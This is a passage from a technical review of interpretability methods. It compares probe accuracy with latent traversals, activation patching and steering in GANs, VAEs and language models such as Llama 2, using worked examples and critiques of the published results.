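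Elabid and colleagues also examined whether the probes relied on the length of the text string, which has a rank correlation of 0.98 with the number of non-hydrogen atoms. Removing what four simple string statistics could predict lowered the R-squared for the number of non-hydrogen atoms from 0.98 to 0.66. Moving along the direction for this number still added atoms, which they take as a sign that the latent space represents more than string length. The traversal is weak evidence for that, because longer strings usually describe larger molecules, so moving along a direction for string length would also add atoms.

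### Holding other features fixed

If researchers have labels for a side effect, they can often reduce it by changing the direction. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019), which introduced InterFaceGAN, did this for age and glasses, which are correlated because older people wear glasses more often. *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020) used the same method to study correlated attributes in more detail.

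The method subtracts from the direction v the part that lies along the other feature's probe weights n:

v′ = v − ((v·n) / (n·n)) n

The new direction is perpendicular to n, so moving along it leaves the other probe's prediction unchanged. With several features to hold fixed, their weights form the columns of a matrix N, and the formula becomes

v′ = v − N(NᵀN)⁻¹Nᵀv

This solves the earlier lighting problem, in which z₁ was age plus lighting and z₂ was lighting. The coefficients for age were (1, −1), and moving along them darkened the face. The coefficients for lighting are (0, 1), and subtracting the age coefficients' overlap with them leaves (1, 0). Moving along this direction changes only age.

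The vector n has to be the other feature's prediction coefficients. In the grey-hair example, the PLS weight vectors are (0.78, 0.62) for age and (0.62, 0.78) for hair. Making the age vector perpendicular to the hair vector gives a direction proportional to (1, −0.8), which darkens the hair by 0.8 units for each unit of age. Making it perpendicular to the hair coefficients, (0, 1), gives a direction proportional to (1, 0), which changes age without changing the hair.

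Even with the right vectors, the method holds only the other probe's prediction constant. The feature that probe predicts can still change if the probe is inaccurate or the decoder responds nonlinearly. The method also doesn't control for features that nobody labelled. When the two vectors are nearly parallel, little of the original direction remains. If v is the age probe's coefficient vector and has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with n, the researcher has to move 3.2 times as far to raise predicted age by the same amount, which may take her beyond the range of the data.

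Some features change together no matter how the researcher chooses the direction. When Müller and colleagues varied a single latent variable for chest X-rays, the patient's position and the appearance of the lungs both changed.

### Grids of faces rated by people

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, combined these steps on a large scale to find out which attributes of a face cause gender classifiers to make mistakes. Attributes such as skin colour and hair length are correlated in photographs of real people, so the researchers tried to generate faces that differed in one attribute at a time.

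They generated 5,000 random faces with StyleGAN2. Five people rated each face on each of seven attributes, and on how fake it looked. The researchers didn't use a classifier's labels because its biases would have entered the directions. They fitted ridge regressions on the latent vectors to predict age, gender, skin colour and hair length, and linear SVMs to predict facial hair, makeup and smiling. They then made each direction perpendicular to the weights for the other attributes.

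Next they built grids of eight faces, combining two levels each of skin colour, hair length and gender. They moved each random starting vector to a point where all three models gave a neutral value. From there, they moved along each unit-length direction v by

c / (v·n)

where n contains the weights of that attribute's model and c is the change they wanted in its output. They chose the values of c by trial and error and used the same values for every grid.

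People then rated all 8,000 faces in the 1,000 grids. The two rounds of rating produced 520,000 judgements in about ten hours. In later analyses, the researchers used these ratings instead of the intended values, because the two sometimes differed. In one grid, for example, people saw a man where the model should have produced a woman. The researchers also discarded faces that looked fake or fell between categories, which left 5,713.

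Before the directions were adjusted, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. The adjustment removed this effect in the examples. It barely changed the skin-colour direction, which was already nearly perpendicular to the others. But lengthening a man's hair still sometimes gave him a beard, even though facial hair was one of the modelled attributes. Changing dark-skinned men's faces into women's tended to add earrings, which nobody had rated.

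Balakrishnan and colleagues used the ratings to control for some of these side effects. They predicted the classifiers' errors from all the rated attributes together and found that skin colour had a negligible effect, while facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age all mattered. In photographs of members of parliament, the classifiers had seemed to do worst on dark-skinned women. The researchers attribute the difference between the two results to the correlation between hair length and skin colour in those photographs. However, their regression could not control for earrings, which a classifier might well use to recognise women.

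### Scoring directions on several attributes at once

Human ratings are expensive, so more recent work often uses trained networks as raters. Vali and Bäckström (2024), in *Unsupervised Panoptic Interpretation of Latent Spaces in GANs Using Space-Filling Vector Quantization*, compared directions from their own method with those from GANSpace, LatentCLR and SeFa. All four methods find directions without labels, and people name the directions afterwards, but the same scoring works for a direction from a probe.

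Vali and Bäckström started from 1,000 random latent vectors and took 20 steps each way, producing 41 faces per vector. Separate networks rated gender, age, smile, race and three head angles. For each direction, they correlated the step number with each of the seven ratings and rescaled the correlations so that their absolute values summed to 1. The table gives some of the averages, with the values for the three head angles added together.

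| Intended change | Method | Gender | Age | Smile | Race | Head angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | GANSpace | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Gender | Vali and Bäckström | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Age | SeFa | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Age | Vali and Bäckström | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Smile | GANSpace | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Smile | Vali and Bäckström | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

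The GANSpace direction for smiling was almost unrelated to the smile rating but strongly related to age. Vali and Bäckström's own direction for age was as closely related to head angle as to age. Neither problem would be visible without the columns for the other features.

The rescaled correlations do not reflect the size of each change. If a direction aged a face by 40 years and shifted the other six ratings by tiny but perfectly steady amounts, all seven attributes would score 0.14. A matrix of slopes would show that only age had changed much. The comparison also lacks random directions, so it does not show how high these scores can get by chance.

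Another network scored whether the shifted face still looked like the same person, on a scale from 0 to 1. Along Vali and Bäckström's smile direction, the score fell from 0.96 for the shortest shifts to 0.48 for the longest. Along the GANSpace direction for gender, it fell from 0.85 to 0.08.

### Why long straight steps leave the data

Damage from long shifts is to be expected, because a decoder learns only from the latent vectors it receives in training. Kilcher, Lucchi and Hofmann (2017), in *Semantic Interpolation in Implicit Models*, worked out where these vectors lie for a GAN whose d latent numbers are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The squared length of such a vector follows a chi-squared distribution:

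mean of ‖z‖² = d, variance of ‖z‖² = 2d

The squared length of a 512-number latent vector has a mean of 512 and a standard deviation of 32. About 95 per cent of the vectors therefore have lengths between 21.2 and 24, so they form a thin shell around the origin. The density is highest at the origin, but the region near it has so little volume that hardly any training vectors fall there.

A shift of length α from a typical vector gives a squared length of about

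‖z + αu‖² ≈ d + α²

because u is nearly perpendicular to most vectors. A shift of 3 increases the length only from 22.6 to 22.8, which is still well inside the shell. A shift of 20 increases it to 30.2, far beyond anything the decoder received in training. A traversal that starts from the average has the opposite problem. With shifts of up to 3, all its points have lengths between 0 and 3, deep inside the shell. The decoder may still produce sensible outputs there, but it has to extrapolate from training vectors farther out.

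Straight lines between two random vectors also cut through the interior. Their midpoint is shorter than the endpoints by a factor of about √2, which gives a length of 16 in this example. Kilcher and colleagues measured the mismatch between the squared lengths of training vectors and those of midpoints by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is

(d/2)(1 − log 2)

and so grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. They tested the effect on a GAN for celebrity faces by moving between points on opposite sides of the origin. Near the middle the pictures broke down, and the discriminator's score dropped sharply. With few latent numbers, the pictures remained satisfactory. Opposite points are the worst case, since the line between them passes through the origin itself.

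One remedy is to follow an arc along the shell. This kept the discriminator's score level, but the path often passed through faces unrelated to either end. Kilcher and colleagues instead trained GANs on latent vectors whose lengths did not depend on the number of dimensions, and straight paths then worked well. This does not help someone testing an existing network, who can only keep the steps short or follow a curved path.

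The exact figures apply only to independent normal latent numbers. StyleGAN2, for instance, converts its random vector into a second latent vector with a more complicated distribution, and most face editing uses the second vector. In such a space, the researcher can compare the Mahalanobis distances of the shifted vectors with those of ordinary ones.

### Curved paths

A direction that works at the starting point may also stop working further on. Balakrishnan, Gadde and colleagues (2022), in *Rayleigh EigenDirections (REDs)*, choose a new direction after every step. Their method needs one function of the latent vector for what should change, such as the pixels of the hair, and another for what should stay fixed, such as the 512 numbers with which a face-recognition network describes a person's identity. Let J_c and J_f be the matrices of slopes of these two functions at the current point.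 The method looks for a small shift δ of fixed length that maximises

‖J_c δ‖² subject to J_f δ ≈ 0

The method restricts δ to shifts that hardly affect the fixed features and finds the leading eigenvectors of J_cᵀJ_c within that set. It moves a short way along one of these eigenvectors, recomputes the slopes, and continues in the allowed direction closest to the previous one. With 512 latent dimensions, each recomputation takes 1,025 evaluations of both functions.

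If the set of faces with the same identity is curved, the gap between it and a straight path grows with the square of the distance travelled. In tests from 50 starting faces, curved paths preserved identity better than straight ones while changing the hair or face shape just as much, and random directions did worst.

Local slopes are less useful for features that are nearly binary. For most faces, a small shift hardly changes gender, so the slopes are near zero and noise can swamp them. For gender, the curved paths failed more often than a single direction from a linear model. The method also has no term that keeps the path close to the training data. In traversals of living rooms, visual errors increased with distance as the path entered parts of the latent space with few training vectors.

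A curved path of this kind is also limited as a test of a probe, because the method finds its directions from the decoder and the measuring functions, without using the probe. If the path changes a person's age, the decoder can produce that change from the starting point, but moving along the probe's own direction might still do something else. A nonlinear probe can be tested by following the gradient of its prediction at each point. Elabid and colleagues propose this for properties such as the number of spiro atoms in a molecule (a spiro atom is the only atom that two rings share). A linear probe predicted this number with an R-squared of 0.09, while a small neural network reached 0.63.

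## When the probe and the decoder disagree

A probe tests what the encoder puts into the latent vector, and a traversal tests what the decoder does with it. An autoencoder has to reconstruct its input, so the two networks usually agree to some extent, but they need not agree about every feature. A researcher who runs both tests can get any of four results.

| Probe score | Traversal | What the result supports | Other explanations to check |
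|---|---|---|---|
| High | Feature changes | The vector contains the feature in a linearly readable form, and the decoder responds along this direction | A correlated feature produces both results |
| High | No change | The vector contains the feature, but this decoder does not use this direction to produce it | The steps were too short, or the decoder uses a different direction |
| Low | Feature changes | The decoder can produce the feature along this direction | Noisy labels, a narrow sample or a curved code lowered the score |
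| Low | No change | There is no evidence of the feature in this form | The code is nonlinear |

A low score from a linear probe does not prove that the feature is missing. In the driving model of Mammen and colleagues, a linear probe for the durations of a manoeuvre's three phases had R-squared values of 0.07 to 0.11, while a small neural network trained on the same latent vectors reached 0.46 to 0.66.

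### A readable number that the decoder ignores

Suppose a standardised latent number z₁ has a correlation of 0.95 with age, in portraits of people whose ages have a standard deviation of 15 years. Suppose also that all the decoder's weights on z₁ are zero. A probe that uses z₁ alone has an R-squared of 0.95², or 0.90. Moving z₁ from −3 to 3 raises the probe's predicted age by 85.5 years, but the decoder outputs the same face at every step.

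A probe that uses many latent numbers can hide this disagreement. Suppose another number, z₂, has a correlation of 0.8 with age, and the decoder adds 12 years to the face for each unit of z₂. The first PLS weight vector is (0.76, 0.64), so moving one unit along it adds 7.7 years. The traversal looks successful even though the decoder ignores the number with the largest weight. Moving each number separately would reveal which ones the decoder ignores.

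The opposite case, where the traversal works but the probe does poorly, can occur in a GAN because the latent vectors of real photographs have to be estimated by a search. Suppose the generator sets age from a single latent number, adding ten years per unit, but the search recovers that number with an independent error whose variance is three times the number's own. A probe for age then has an R-squared of at most 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25, while a traversal still adds ten years per unit. With enough photographs, the first PLS weight vector would still point in the right direction, because independent errors do not change the covariances between the latent numbers and age.

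### Decoding a shifted vector and encoding it again

Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, developed a way to find ignored latent numbers without labels. They change a latent vector, decode it, encode the resulting image, and see which latent numbers have changed. With decoder g and encoder f, the latent response is

h(z) = f(g(z))

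The method relies on how a VAE is trained. The decoder receives noisy versions of each latent vector and has to produce the same image from all of them, so small deviations come to have little effect on its output. Encoding the decoded image then returns roughly the original vector without the noise.

To test latent number j, Leeb and colleagues replace it with a random draw and leave the others alone. If z′ is the changed vector, the latent response matrix has the entries

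M_jk = √(½ E[(h_k(z′) − h_k(z))²])

M_jk measures how much changing number j changes number k. A diagonal entry is 0 if the encoder cannot detect the change. It is about 1 if the encoder recovers the new value exactly, because the difference between two independent draws from a standard normal distribution has variance 2. In the portrait example, the decoder ignores z₁, so the decoded faces are identical and the whole row for z₁ is zero, despite the correlation of 0.95.

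With labels, the same method can connect latent numbers to named features. For each feature c, the researchers choose images that are identical except in c and take the replacement values from those images' latent vectors. The conditioned response matrix then has the entries

M*_cj = √(½ E[(h_j(z′) − h_j(z))²]), where z′ differs from z only in number j, by a change that feature c can cause

This works only if the original value of number j comes from the same set of images as its replacement. Otherwise, the replacement would also reflect differences in other features. The published formula leaves out this condition.

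The causal disentanglement score summarises the matrix as

CDS = Σ_j max_c M*_cj / Σ_c Σ_j M*_cj

This score is the share of the responses that remains when each latent number counts only towards the feature it responds to most. If one latent number has responses of 0.9 and 0.1 to two features, and another has 0.2 and 0.8, the score is (0.9 + 0.8)/2, or 0.85. It becomes 0.70 after rescaling so that the lowest possible score is 0.

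Leeb and colleagues trained β-VAEs with 12 or 24 latent numbers on 3D-Shapes, a set of artificial images of an object in a room. They compared their score with DCI-D, which measures, without using the decoder, how exclusively each latent number predicts one feature.

| β | CDS, 12 numbers | DCI-D, 12 numbers | CDS, 24 numbers | DCI-D, 24 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
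| 2 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

They suggest that DCI-D is lower because it counts correlations that have no effect on the decoded image. The formulas could also explain the gap, since DCI-D uses entropy, which penalises small secondary connections more heavily than the CDS formula does. For a latent number with 90 per cent of its connection to one of two features and 10 per cent to the other, the CDS formula gives 0.80 and the entropy formula gives 0.53.

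One case from the model with 24 latent numbers and a β of 4 is better evidence. The predictive measure linked numbers 4 and 20 to the object's size. Changing number 20 also changed number 4 after re-encoding, but changing number 4 did not change number 20. The conditioned matrix attributed size mainly to number 20 and suggested that number 4 affected shape. A researcher who chose number 4 for its correlation with size would probably have seen the object's shape change instead of its size.

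To adapt the method to a PLS direction u, one can shift a vector along u, decode it, encode the result and apply the probe to the new vector. If the decoder ignores u, this prediction does not rise, whereas the probe's prediction for the shifted vector rises anyway. This check does not replace an independent measurement of the output. Leeb and colleagues' experiments used small benchmark datasets, and their matrices only test changes along single latent numbers.

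The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) includes the causal disentanglement score among its metrics for the same reason, that a latent number can correlate with a feature without affecting it in new samples. In later work, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, measured the decoder's response directly. Their causal effect strength is the average squared change in the output when one latent number changes:

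CES(i) = E[‖g(z) − g(z′)‖²]

Across 90 training runs with six kinds of VAE and five datasets, models that scored higher on DCI disentanglement tended to have a lower average effect strength within each dataset. Training for disentanglement can switch off some latent numbers entirely, which lowers the average, so a lower average does not mean that the useful latent numbers had weaker effects. Effect strength also counts changed pixels without identifying the feature that changed, so it can complement a probe's result but cannot confirm it.

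### Predictive information that the decoder lacks

Readable information that the decoder does not use is especially likely in a supervised VAE, which learns to reconstruct its input and predict a label at the same time. Neuroscientists use such models to find brain activity related to a behaviour, and then use the decoder to choose what to stimulate. Tu, Talbot and colleagues (2021), in *Supervising the Decoder of Variational Autoencoders to Improve Scientific Utility*, explained why this can go wrong. For a recording x, a latent vector z and a behaviour y, training maximises

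E[log p(x, z) − log q(z|x) + λ log p(y|z)]

Without the last term, the encoder's distribution q would match the posterior as closely as it could. The posterior is the distribution of latent vectors that the decoder implies for a given recording. The last term rewards the encoder for departing from the posterior whenever this improves the prediction of behaviour. That term does not include the decoder's weights, so the decoder need not change to match the encoder.

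Tu and colleagues measure the discrepancy, which reconstruction error does not reveal, by holding the decoder fixed, training a new encoder without labels, and computing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and new encoders' distributions.

Talbot, Keller and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Principal Component Regression via Variational Inference*, remove the discrepancy in models with a linear decoder, x = Wz + noise. The columns of W are the loadings, which show how the recording changes when each latent number rises, so a traversal along a latent number follows its loadings. Their method has no separate encoder. It takes latent vectors from the decoder's posterior and maximises

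Σ(log p(xᵢ) + μ E[log p(yᵢ|z)]), with z drawn from p(z|xᵢ)

Only changes to the loadings or the final classifier can then improve the prediction, so the decoder must contain information about the behaviour.

They tested this in a simulation with 440 measurements that depended on ten hidden factors. The outcome depended on the factor with the lowest variance, which affected only 40 of the measurements. They fitted each model with five latent numbers, then simulated 100 stimulations, each raising ten measurements by one unit. They picked these ten at random from the 50 with the largest weights in the model's generative part. The table gives the average change in the outcome and the AUC, which is the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

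| Model | AUC | Average change in the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised VAE, using its encoder | 0.995 | not tested |
| Supervised VAE, using its decoder's posterior | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Principal component regression | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| Generative principal component regression | 0.96 | 0.89 |

Stimulation based on the loadings was less than half as effective as it could have been, even though the encoder's score was nearly perfect. However, the encoder's weights identified the 40 relevant measurements, so choosing targets from those weights might have worked better here. The simulation also assumes that changing a measurement changes the outcome, which may not hold in a brain.

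Talbot and colleagues found the same discrepancy in recordings from mice. For 26 mice in stressful and calm conditions, the supervised VAE's encoder predicted stress with an AUC of 0.93, but its decoder's posterior reached only 0.83. Generative principal component regression reached 0.91, close to the 0.94 of ordinary penalised regressions. For 28 mice near either another mouse or an object, the supervised VAE's posterior had an AUC of 0.51, almost chance, while generative principal component regression reached 0.57. That is still weak, but an earlier study had used a model with a similar score to design stimulation that changed social behaviour. Talbot and colleagues did not stimulate any animals to compare the methods.

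They also tested PLS on predicting one brain region's activity from the others. In the nucleus accumbens, PLS had a mean squared error of 0.19, compared with 0.12 for the new method and 0.28 for principal component regression. In the hippocampus, PLS did almost as well as the new method, with 0.50 against 0.48.

### Whether probe accuracy predicts control

Recent studies, mostly of language models, show that accurate probes do not reliably give directions that control the output, so researchers cannot skip the traversal. In language models, the equivalent of a traversal is steering, which adds a direction to a latent vector while the model runs.

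Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found that a trained probe was more than 93 per cent accurate at every layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B, yet steering at the early layers had no effect on the probability of the target word. Billa predicted steering effects better by applying the model's output layer to the latent vectors at earlier layers and counting how often this gave the correct word. Across 24 concepts, the highest accuracy on this measure had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, depending on the model.

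Some of that correlation comes from concepts that scored near zero on both. Without these concepts, the correlation was only about 0.5 in two smaller models, though it was at least 0.84 in three others. The measure also failed for gender in one model, where the target word already had a probability of about 0.4 before steering and steering hardly raised it.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, break the effect of steering into three factors. Let v be the direction and J the matrix of slopes from the latent vector to the model's score for each word. Let r be a list with 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for all others. For a small shift, the change in the concept's total probability is approximately

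sd(Jv) · sd(r) · corr(r, Jv)

where the standard deviations and the correlation run over the vocabulary, weighted by each word's current probability. The first factor, capacity, is how strongly the output responds to the direction at all. Responsiveness, sd(r), is low when the concept's words are very unlikely in the context or already almost certain. Alignment, the correlation, shows whether the shift favours the concept's words over others. Probe accuracy does not measure any of these.

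In tests on 50 concepts in four language models, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84 per cent, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95 per cent. When alignment was low, steering could make the concept less likely. The difference of means had 26 per cent more capacity than the probes' weights. When Shafran and Geva restricted the probes to directions with high capacity, steering improved by 17 to 118 per cent, depending on the model, while median accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent. The restricted probes often performed about as well as the difference of means, which is the first PLS direction for a yes-or-no feature.

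Probe accuracy sometimes predicts how much steering at a given layer will help. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compared the two across layers of speech models and found a rank correlation of 0.64 for age in HuBERT, but only 0.004 for sex or gender in Whisper. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of errors by medical language models, the probe's confidence in a case did not predict the effect of steering on it (the correlation was −0.002).

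For image generators, *Predicting Steerability in Generative Models*, a small student project from 2026, proposes a measure based on the decoder. For many latent vectors z, it computes the direction that most quickly changes a classifier's output c for the decoded image x:

d(z) = Jᵀ∇c

Here J is the matrix of slopes of the decoder, and ∇c contains the slopes of the classifier's output with respect to the pixels. The measure is the share of the variance of these directions that lies along their first principal component:

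VE₁ = λ₁ / Σλ_k

A high VE₁ should mean that one direction controls the feature everywhere. The project reports that VE₁ predicted control better than probes did on dSprites, a set of simple shapes with five features. It tested only one kind of VAE with three random starts, which is too little to show that the measure works in general. The formula also fails when d(z) is the same everywhere, the ideal case for a traversal, because the variance is then zero and VE₁ is undefined. Not subtracting the mean would fix this.

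### A pathway that is normally inactive

Even a successful intervention may not show how a network normally works. Activation patching along a single direction replaces a latent vector's position along that direction with the position from another input. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found that such patching can change the output through a pathway that is normally inactive.

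Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The signal passes through h₃. The output ignores h₁, and h₂ could affect the output but is always zero. Now take the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 and patch in the position from another input, x′. The hidden units become

((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

and the output is x′. The direction seems to carry the input, but the patch only worked because the difference in h₁ moved h₂ away from zero.

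They found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, when it completed sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. They searched for a direction that would make the model prefer the wrong name, both in the hidden units of one layer and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions of the hidden units have no effect on that layer's output. The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

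| What they patched | Hidden units | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that the relevant later computation ignores | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

In the hidden units, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that could not affect the output by itself, and patching the whole vector did not help at all. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks.

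Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, regard such results as facts about how networks distribute information, not as illusions. They also argue that the check can reject a genuine direction. In the copying network, h₃'s direction is (0, 0, 1), and removing its ignored part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this remainder from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives 1.8 instead of the correct 5.

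This result depends on the remainder having length 0.45. Makelov and colleagues patch along vectors of length one, and rescaling the remainder to length one gives 5 again. A footnote in the reply incorrectly states that rescaling would increase the loss. But the misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, so the check cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, and the reply correctly states that it is not a general test.

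Wu and colleagues also object that the 46.7 per cent effect changed only 4.2 per cent of the model's answers, which they consider a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of the network contribute to an answer, so one part can matter even if it doesn't change the answer by itself. The objection to a further experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, is stronger because each direction came from a single pair of facts and might not work for others.

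PLS directions are less prone to this problem than directions found by searching for an effect on the output. The first PLS weight vector gives no weight to a latent number that never varies. In the copying network, this vector is (0.71, 0, 0.71), and a shift along it changes the output only through h₃. But real latent numbers are rarely constant, and the prediction coefficients β can give a large weight to one that barely varies. A long traversal along β can then push that number far beyond its usual range and activate a pathway that ordinary inputs do not use.

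## Tests on language models

In a language model, the later layers act as the decoder. A researcher asks the model a question, shifts an internal vector while the model is running, and reads the answer. When the feature is a number, such as a year of birth, the researcher can compare this answer directly with the one the model gives without the shift, so no classifier or human raters are needed. Much of the work that applies PLS in this way builds on Heinzerling and Inui's study.

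### Predicting the model's answers

Heinzerling and Inui chose six numeric properties that are common in the database Wikidata: year of birth, year of death, population, elevation, latitude and longitude. For each property, they sampled 1,000 well-known people or places and asked the model a question such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" They took the latent vector at the last word fragment of the name, about 30 per cent of the way through the layers. The label was the model's own answer, correct or not, so the probe tests whether the vector predicts what the model will answer, and the model's factual mistakes do not add noise to the labels.

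The table gives the highest R-squared that PLS reached with any number of components.

| Property | Falcon 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Year of death | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Latitude | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Longitude | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Population | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Elevation | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

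PLS used seven components to reach the score of 0.91 for year of birth. In every case, two to six components were enough to reach 95 per cent of the highest score. An earlier study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used principal components and needed 50 to 100 of them. When Heinzerling and Inui shuffled the labels or replaced the latent vectors with random ones, PLS found no predictive components. PLS can fit shuffled labels well on its own training data, so this result also indicates that the scores measure how well it predicts new examples.

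A handful of components is a small number only if the latent vectors use many more dimensions. Heinzerling and Inui cite estimates of about 10 to 70 dimensions for other language models. Predicting latitude in Llama 2 7B took ten components. If that model's vectors used only ten dimensions, the components would cover all of them, and finding latitude in them would be unsurprising.

### Shifting the year of birth

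Heinzerling and Inui define a monotonic representation as one in which a single direction u orders all the examples. If person h was born after person i, and i after person j, their vectors must satisfy

x_h − x_j = α_hj u and x_i − x_j = α_ij u, with α_hj > α_ij > 0

The experiment tests whether shifting one vector further along u makes the model give later and later years. This is weaker than the literal claim, which would require people born in different years to have vectors that differ only along u, even though real people differ in many other ways.

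They took 80 steps along a PLS component, covering its range in the training data, for each of 100 held-out people or places per property. They applied the shift in five neighbouring layers and at up to four neighbouring word fragments, because later computation can undo a change made in one place. They chose the location by searching for the strongest effect on year of birth in Llama 2 7B, and used it for every property and model. They call the directions PLS components but don't specify whether they moved along the weights or the loadings.

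Llama 2 13B correctly answers that Karl Popper was born in 1902. The table shows its answers at the two ends of the range for each of the first six components, and the rank correlation between step and answer.

| Component | Lowest step | Highest step | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1815 | 1941 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 1902 | 1955 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 1902 | 1980 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 1858 | 1980 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 1880 | 2012 | 0.98 |
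| 6 | 1906 | 1929 | 0.39 |

The fifth component controlled the answer more steadily than the first, although the first covaries most with the model's answers. Along the first component, the year in the answer fell to 1619 partway down the range, then returned to 1888. PLS ranks components by this covariance, which does not determine how strongly the later layers respond to each one. This single example does not show that the fifth component is generally better, but it is a good reason to try several components.

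Across the held-out examples, the mean rank correlation was 0.84 for year of birth, 0.88 for elevation, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. The order by probe score was different. Elevation had by far the lowest R-squared, 0.43, but one of the strongest effects, while longitude had an R-squared of 0.79 and the weakest effect of these four. Longitude's correlation may be low because its values jump from 180 to −180 degrees, which breaks the ordering.

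The rank correlation can be high even when the answer changes abruptly. If the answer stays the same for half the steps, jumps once to a later year and stays there, the rank correlation is √3/2, or 0.87. For the German town of Zittau, the rank correlation along the first population component was 0.98, but the answers ranged from 12,000 to 7.5 billion, roughly the population of the Earth. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the model jumps between numbers that are frequent in its training text. The averages are still good evidence that the direction of the shift matters, because a direction that raised some people's years and lowered others' would give an average close to zero.

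*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) avoids some of the jumps by using probabilities in place of written answers. It gives Llama 2 7B a sentence such as "Karl Popper was born in 19" and computes the expected next digit

E[d] = Σ d · P(d)

where P(d) is the probability of each digit d from 0 to 9. A shift that moves probability from the 1920s to the 1930s raises this figure even if the most likely answer stays the same. The study uses year of birth because earlier work had already found a direction that controls it, so when a probe's direction fails to do so, the probe is at fault. It argues that probes fitted without a penalty favour features that fail under intervention. Its data contain 8,000 people and 4,096 latent numbers, fewer than two people per weight, and unpenalised weights are unstable under such conditions.

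### Side effects on other properties

To look for side effects, Heinzerling and Inui shifted a vector along the direction for one property and asked the model about another. They added three more properties, including the year a person started working. The table gives the mean rank correlations.

| Model | Property they meant to change | Other properties |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.65 | 0.53 |
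| Llama 2 13B | 0.85 | 0.58 |

In the smaller model, a shift meant for one property affected the others almost as consistently as the intended one. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that this model uses the same directions for small and large numbers across properties, and that later layers turn them into a year or a population depending on the question. The larger model may combine such shared directions with more specific ones. They present this as a hypothesis, and two models are too few to show that size explains the difference.

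Some side effects may be appropriate. For example, moving along the direction for year of birth also changed the year of death, with a rank correlation of 0.68, and people born later normally die later. But this does not explain side effects on unrelated properties. Rank correlations also do not measure the size of these changes, so a side effect of 0.58 could be a change of two years or two hundred. The controls with shuffled labels and random vectors tested the regression, so they do not show how much a shift along an arbitrary direction would change the answers.

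The published averages are not fully consistent. For Llama 2 13B, the mean is 0.85, with a reported spread of 0.07 across properties. If that spread is a standard deviation over nine properties, no property could score as low as the 0.55 given for longitude.

Heinzerling and Inui add that they tested only popular people and places, common properties and questions in English, for which the training text is likely to be richest. Since PLS needed several components to predict most properties well, they expect shifts along several directions at once to give finer control.

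### Comparing two people

A model could use one vector to state a birth year and something else to decide which of two people is older. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) tested in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* whether the directions that predict a property also affect comparisons. They asked an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?", using only people and places whose years or latitudes the model had given correctly when asked directly.

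PLS with five components predicted year of birth, year of death and latitude from the vectors at the names, with an R-squared above 0.8 for each. El-Shangiti and colleagues then left the first name alone and shifted the vector h at the last word fragment of the second name along the first PLS component v:

h ← h + αv/‖v‖

If the model uses this direction to compare the two people, making the second person's birth year later should change some answers from no to yes.

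They plot the share of changed answers at each layer, alongside the share for a random direction, but give no overall figure. The PLS component changed clearly more answers than the random direction for years of birth and death, but only slightly more for latitude. All the effects disappeared after about the first half of the layers, perhaps because the model has by then copied the information from the name to later positions in the text.

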